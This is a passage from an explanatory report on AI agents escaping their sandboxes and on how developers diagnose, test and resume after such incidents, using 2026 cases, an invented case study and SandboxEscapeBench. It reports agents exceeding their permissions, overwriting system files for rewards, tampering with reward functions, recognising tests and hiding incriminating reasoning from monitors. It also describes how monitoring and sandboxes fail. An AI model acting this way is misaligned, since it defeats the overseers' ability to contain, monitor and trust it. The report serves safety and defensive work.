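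OpenAI also withdrew models. It quarantined the weights of the internal research model that drove most of the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case, in which OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs. Withdrawing a model is quick, but it affects only that model, and agents using another internal model had also broken into the package store.

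ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The four groups' reports may provide independent evidence, but they had not come out as of November.

### The case for and against retraining

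Retraining could make an agent less likely to leave its authorised area on any task, even where the sandbox is misconfigured. The strongest argument for it is that training can reward escapes. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, then overwrote a system file to give itself the same rights. It changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

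Anthropic tested the effect of such rewards in an experiment published in August 2026. It trained a model in the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack both internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

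The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more willing to cross boundaries. It is weaker evidence that repairing the environments would prevent an escape, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated flawed environments in this training and another model simulated the results of every tool call. Anthropic's spring review flagged just over 10% of the environments in its normal mix. Anthropic reports separately that environments designed to teach alignment can substantially reduce cheating, which supports retraining more directly. A developer would still have to measure whether fewer agents write outside their directories in ordinary coding work.

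The main concern about retraining is that penalising a signal that monitors rely on can teach a model to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI published training practices intended to reduce this risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training can't directly reward the model for harmless-looking reasoning. The practices also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, which graders can detect from the models' actions and results.

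Developers don't always manage to keep reasoning and grading apart. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) in a fraction of its runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. OpenAI made a similar mistake, and its analysis presents evidence that this did not make its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. This is reassuring about those runs, but stronger or longer pressure on the reasoning could still make models harder to monitor.

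Stray file writes should be easier to train against than deception, because the operating system can record them and a grader could penalise any write outside the authorised area without reading the model's reasoning. But the model might then learn a way to write files that isn't recorded, or learn to change a permitted file that another program later runs. The developer should therefore keep some detection methods out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

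A team that only uses the model can't do any of this, but it can change the instructions or choose another version, and it can send the developer the transcript and replay results. Even a developer needs other fixes while it repairs the training. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring so that staff could repair them.

### The decision record

*RCA2* has the investigating team present its recommended actions to a senior leader for approval. In the invented case, the team does this on the third day after the incident. The record includes the rejected fixes so that the team can reconsider them if its reasons for rejecting them no longer hold.

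The new operating-system limit would have blocked the installer's writes to the shared cache, and the installation might then have failed. The team therefore gives each run a private package cache in /tmp, where the policy already allows writes. It also copies the billing settings into /work/app for the failing test to use, so the agent can complete the task without touching another project.

| Fix | Decision | Reason | Owner | Date |
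|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the write policy and let the agent report that it is blocked | Adopted | In replays, permission to report cut billing edits from 36% to 6% | Agent developer | Day 4 |
| Limit writes through the operating system, using the written policy | Adopted | Would have blocked all 13 escapes, whichever directory the model named | Platform lead | Day 5 |
| Private package cache for each run | Adopted | Lets installations work under the new limit and stops one run from affecting another | Platform lead | Day 5 |
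| Copy of the billing settings for tests | Adopted | The agent can finish the task inside its own directory | Billing lead | Day 5 |
| Freeze runs automatically at severity levels 2 and 3 | Adopted | Hourly checks gave the agent 40 minutes to make escapes | Security engineer | Day 7 |
| Separate, narrower credentials for each run | Adopted | The team has to replace the revoked credentials anyway | Security engineer | Day 7 |
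| Supplier's patch to the harness | Adopted | Corrects the limit at its source | Platform lead | Two days after release |
| Model that reads every transcript | Deferred | The team doesn't yet know how often escapes happen | Security engineer | Review on day 30 |
| Separate virtual machine for each run | Deferred | Would protect the host from many kernel flaws, but needs weeks of work | Platform lead | Review on day 90 |
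| Human approval of every run | Rejected | Costs more than it could save, and people would stop reading | Team lead | Day 3 |
| Withdrawal of the model | Rejected | A correct limit stops all 13 writes, and another model might behave in the same way | Team lead | Day 3, reopened if an agent gets past the new limit |
| Retraining | Rejected | Only the model's developer can do it, so the team sends the transcript and replay results | Team lead | Day 3 |

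## Testing the fixes and deciding when to resume

The decision record lists fixes and their deadlines. Before the team in the invented case lets agents back into /work, it has to find out whether the fixes work and what they break. Five tests cover most of this. The team runs the quick, predictable ones first, since a limit that fails a test with a short script isn't worth testing with an expensive model.

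### Five tests, in order

The team starts with its script from the diagnosis, which names /work in its first call and then tries to create a test file in /work/billing. It also runs the script on the old setup, where the write should still succeed. If the write fails there, the script can't detect the fault. On the new setup, the kernel refuses the write. But the harness will keep its faulty calculation until the supplier's patch arrives, and the team's own limit would block the write even if the patch didn't work, so the team will test the patch on an isolated copy with that limit switched off.

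The tests have to use the software versions that agents will run. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February but had not yet released a new version.

Next, the team tests variants of the flaw. The script tries to reach /work/billing by its full path, through ".." and through a symbolic link, and also targets a neighbouring folder with a similar name and a new file beneath a linked folder. For each of these five routes, it tries to write, rename, delete and change permissions, first with the harness's tools and then with shell commands, making 40 attempts in total. In the invented case, the kernel blocks every write, renaming and deletion, but a shell command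 can still change the billing files' permissions because the team used Landlock, which has traditionally not restricted permission changes. The team adds a read-only mount, repeats all 40 attempts, and checks that the agent can still write to /work/app and /tmp.

The team waits until then to bring back the model and replay the original task. It counts attempts to write outside the authorised area separately from writes that succeed. With every fix in place, the agent finishes the task in all 50 replays and never tries to edit the billing files. These replays are good evidence about the new task and instructions, but they don't test the limit, because the agent never tried to cross it. The team therefore runs 50 more replays with the original instructions and the test that the agent couldn't pass. The agent tries to edit the billing files in 19 of them, and the kernel refuses every attempt.

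An agent's behavior after a refusal also matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that begins just after an automatic reviewer has rejected a model's action. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a poor configuration to avoid the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never tried to get around the reviewer in this test.

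In the fourth test, the team runs 200 recent, ordinary tasks under both the old limits and the new ones, on isolated copies. Eleven tasks finish under the old limits but fail under the new ones, and three do the reverse. Those three are probably due to chance, so some of the 11 failures probably are too. The transcripts show that six of the 11 failures involve a tool that saves its settings in the home directory. The team configures the tool to use /tmp instead and repeats the earlier tests, because staff can easily undo a limit while trying to get work running again.

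Finally, the team triggers the alarm on purpose. The new limit should make an escape impossible, so the team creates a decoy folder that the sandbox allows but the policy forbids, and has a script write a file there. The harness freezes the run in four seconds. The engineer on call responds within three minutes in the afternoon, but when the team repeats the drill at 3 a.m., nobody responds for 41 minutes because the alert goes to a colleague on leave. OpenAI learned during an incident in September that its automatic stop didn't work. A drill like this might have revealed the problem earlier.

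### How many clean runs are enough

If each run has the same probability *p* of an escape and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no escape in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the limit to the company from the earlier monitoring example, which runs agents 100,000 times a day.

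| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Escapes a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 5,800 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 0.5 |

That company had 10 escapes a day before it fixed anything. Even after 30,000 test runs without an escape, the fix could still have changed nothing. To show that the fix had removed 95% of the escapes, the company would need 600,000 runs without one, which equals its entire workload for six days. No team will run that many tests before agents resume, so they have to get much of the evidence by monitoring the agents' work afterward.

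Replaying a task that often went wrong is far more efficient. The agent in the invented case edited the billing files in 36% of the original replays. If nothing had changed, 10 clean replays in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. A few dozen replays can show that a common failure has become much less common, but not that it has become rare.

A reported zero also means little without the number of tests. *Path to Astra* describes a test that OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, by adding tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests. Astra's true rate could be as high as 14% if it took 20 tests, or about 1% if it took 300.

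### When clean runs mislead

The formula assumes that test runs resemble real ones. OpenAI concedes that its test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and one of its models trained for long tasks shows how they can differ. The model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. A 30-minute test would have ended before the violation occurred.

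Runs may also be less independent than they look. Three hundred replays of one task reveal little about other tasks. If agents share a folder, one agent can leave a method there that hundreds of others then use, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If it does this in a share *r* of runs, only *n*(1 − *r*) of the *n* runs count. When a model recognises 90% of 300 tests, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of recognition helps, but may not be enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Teams can reduce the problem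 by basing tests on real work. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, the count of clean runs applies only to the model version that produced it. After a model update, the team has to restart the count, but it can keep the results of the scripted tests because they involved no model. After a harness update, it has to repeat the scripted tests. A team that lets its supplier update the model or harness automatically may not know which evidence still applies.

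### What SandboxEscapeBench measures

A sandbox can pass these tests and still have weaknesses that a more capable agent would find. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models find and use such weaknesses. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released the paper's benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

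It has 18 tasks. Each puts an agent in a container with a known weakness, deliberately added by the researchers, and asks it to read a file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so an agent that gets out is still enclosed. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that starts and runs individual containers, and six the kernel. The agents knew they had to escape but not which weakness was present. They had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

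| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weaknesses | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | a writable host folder, access to Docker's control socket, excessive privileges | high success |
| 3 | 7 | known flaws that need specific knowledge or several steps | 40% of attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | complex flaws in the kernel or container software | no successes |

Marchand and colleagues put Opus 4.5's overall success rate at 49% in their main results and 56% in a later passage. If the lower figure is right, Opus 4.5 succeeded in practically every attempt at the six easiest tasks. Attempts often cost around $1, so an agent could afford many of them.

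Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with Opus 4.5's 56%, which exaggerates the improvement because the 56% is a share of attempts and Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had crashed. If it made the planned 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them, which is still a large improvement. Newer versions aren't always better at escaping, though. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for GPT-5.

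A developer can use the benchmark as a list of mistakes that a capable agent will probably find if it looks. The six easiest tasks are the most useful for this because they resemble ordinary configuration errors. One of them, sharing a writable host folder, is the closest to a stray file write. The benchmark's percentages don't measure how likely a particular developer's sandbox is to fail, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, told the agents to escape and had nobody watching for intrusions. The benchmark also leaves out unpublished flaws and escapes from virtual machines.

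Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume by default that plain Docker isolation is insufficient, and to test their own configurations with the benchmark. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends running the container inside a virtual machine as a bare minimum. They also warn that a configuration may have a weakness even if no model escapes within a given token budget. Such tests need a second enclosure around the first, because models found four unintended routes during the benchmark's development. Two of these used default login details for the enclosing virtual machine.

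### Criteria for resuming in stages

Since no practical number of tests can prove that escapes are rare, agents should return gradually, with each stage supplying evidence for the next. The team in the invented case sets these stages:

| Stage | What runs | Before it starts | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 20 tasks a day on copies of projects, and a person reviews all changes | All five tests passed, damage repaired, owners told | Security engineer and billing lead |
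| Day 17 | 200 tasks a day in /work, with automatic freezing | No escape in 140 runs, every alert explained | The same two and the team lead |
| Day 32 | All agents | No escape in 3,000 further runs, night-time alarm drill passed again | The same three |

If the 140 runs in the first stage produce no escapes, the highest plausible escape rate is about 2%. Another 3,000 runs without an escape in the second stage lower that limit to 0.1%. If an escape occurs at any stage, the team stops the agents until it has explained what happened. After fixing the cause, the team returns the agents to the first stage and restarts the count.

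Any signatory can refuse to approve the agents' return, and the person who most wants them back can't approve it alone. The billing lead signs because another escape could damage the billing team's files. One person can stop the agents without anyone else's agreement.

A team can resume its agents without knowing why one wrote outside its working directory, provided they run under a limit that has blocked the same behaviour. The limit must work regardless of the agent's reason, as the kernel's did 19 times in the replays. If the team doesn't know how the write got through, it has no such limit to rely on and should keep the agents stopped or move them to separate machines.

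### What resumed in 2026, and on what grounds

OpenAI's handling of its long-horizon model comes closest to these stages. Before restoring the internal access it had paused, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with added monitoring and other safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

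OpenAI's examples of missed actions give some reason to doubt that severity judgement. In one, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it could, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also acknowledges that the replays might not repeat the original behaviour, so an action that didn't recur in a replay is weak evidence that the safeguards would have caught it.

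After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then decided workload by workload what could resume, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took the August measures partly because it had judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own rules committed it to pausing development at that risk level.

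OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its safeguards. It restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. This was more cautious than in July, when OpenAI resumed evaluations a day after rebuilding a single service. But the stated reason for restarting was mainly that the requirements were in place, and less than a month later a model in training reached an outside chatbot.

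OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI named no test or threshold, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether it had met that condition.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate across boundaries. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its networks, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported that none of the internet routes the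 agents found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors.

This is better evidence than a list of completed changes, because somebody tried to break the new boundary. But the wording doesn't rule out routes past it that are hard to use, or that are easy to use but visible to the monitors. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after resuming. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the fixes.

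Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal evaluations. According to Raftari, the safeguards Anthropic described afterwards include checking the environment before each evaluation begins. That would address the cause of the incidents at Irregular, where nobody had confirmed that the internet connection was closed. Checking the environment and repairing it, as Anthropic did with its training environments during the spring freeze, are sensible conditions for resuming, but a repaired environment still has to pass a test.

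A company can also decide not to proceed because of test results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authorisation. OpenAI treated this as separate from the September pause and hoped to train later models from the same base.

### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

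*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developers state their claims, present the evidence and explain why it supports them, so a reviewer can challenge each step.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this training stage, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines also ask developers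 to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes in detail who would decide. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. An unanswered priority alert pauses the run automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could undermine the case, the company must activate its plan for pausing every affected run.

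The dissenting report and the veto address a weakness in the June response, when staff let an evaluation continue despite a correct alert. But all the named reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI would also give internal oversight bodies access to the cases, and auditors could check the evidence. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It described oversight more loosely than in the September proposal, saying that decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

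A coding team can write a much shorter case, because its claim is narrower and a script can test most of it. The team in the invented example claims that its agents can write only in /work/app and /tmp, and that the run would freeze within seconds if this limit failed. It attaches the results of the five tests and lists the changes that would invalidate them, such as a new harness version or another shared folder.

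A colleague from another project writes the dissenting report on day 8. She points out that an agent can still change a build script inside /work/app, and that a program outside the sandbox may later run that script with wider permissions. None of the five tests covers this. The team adds a rule that a person must review any changed hook or build script before anything outside the sandbox runs it, and tests the rule with a harmless script. It also corrects the night-time alert and repeats that drill. The security engineer and the billing lead sign on day 9, and the first 20 tasks run the next morning.
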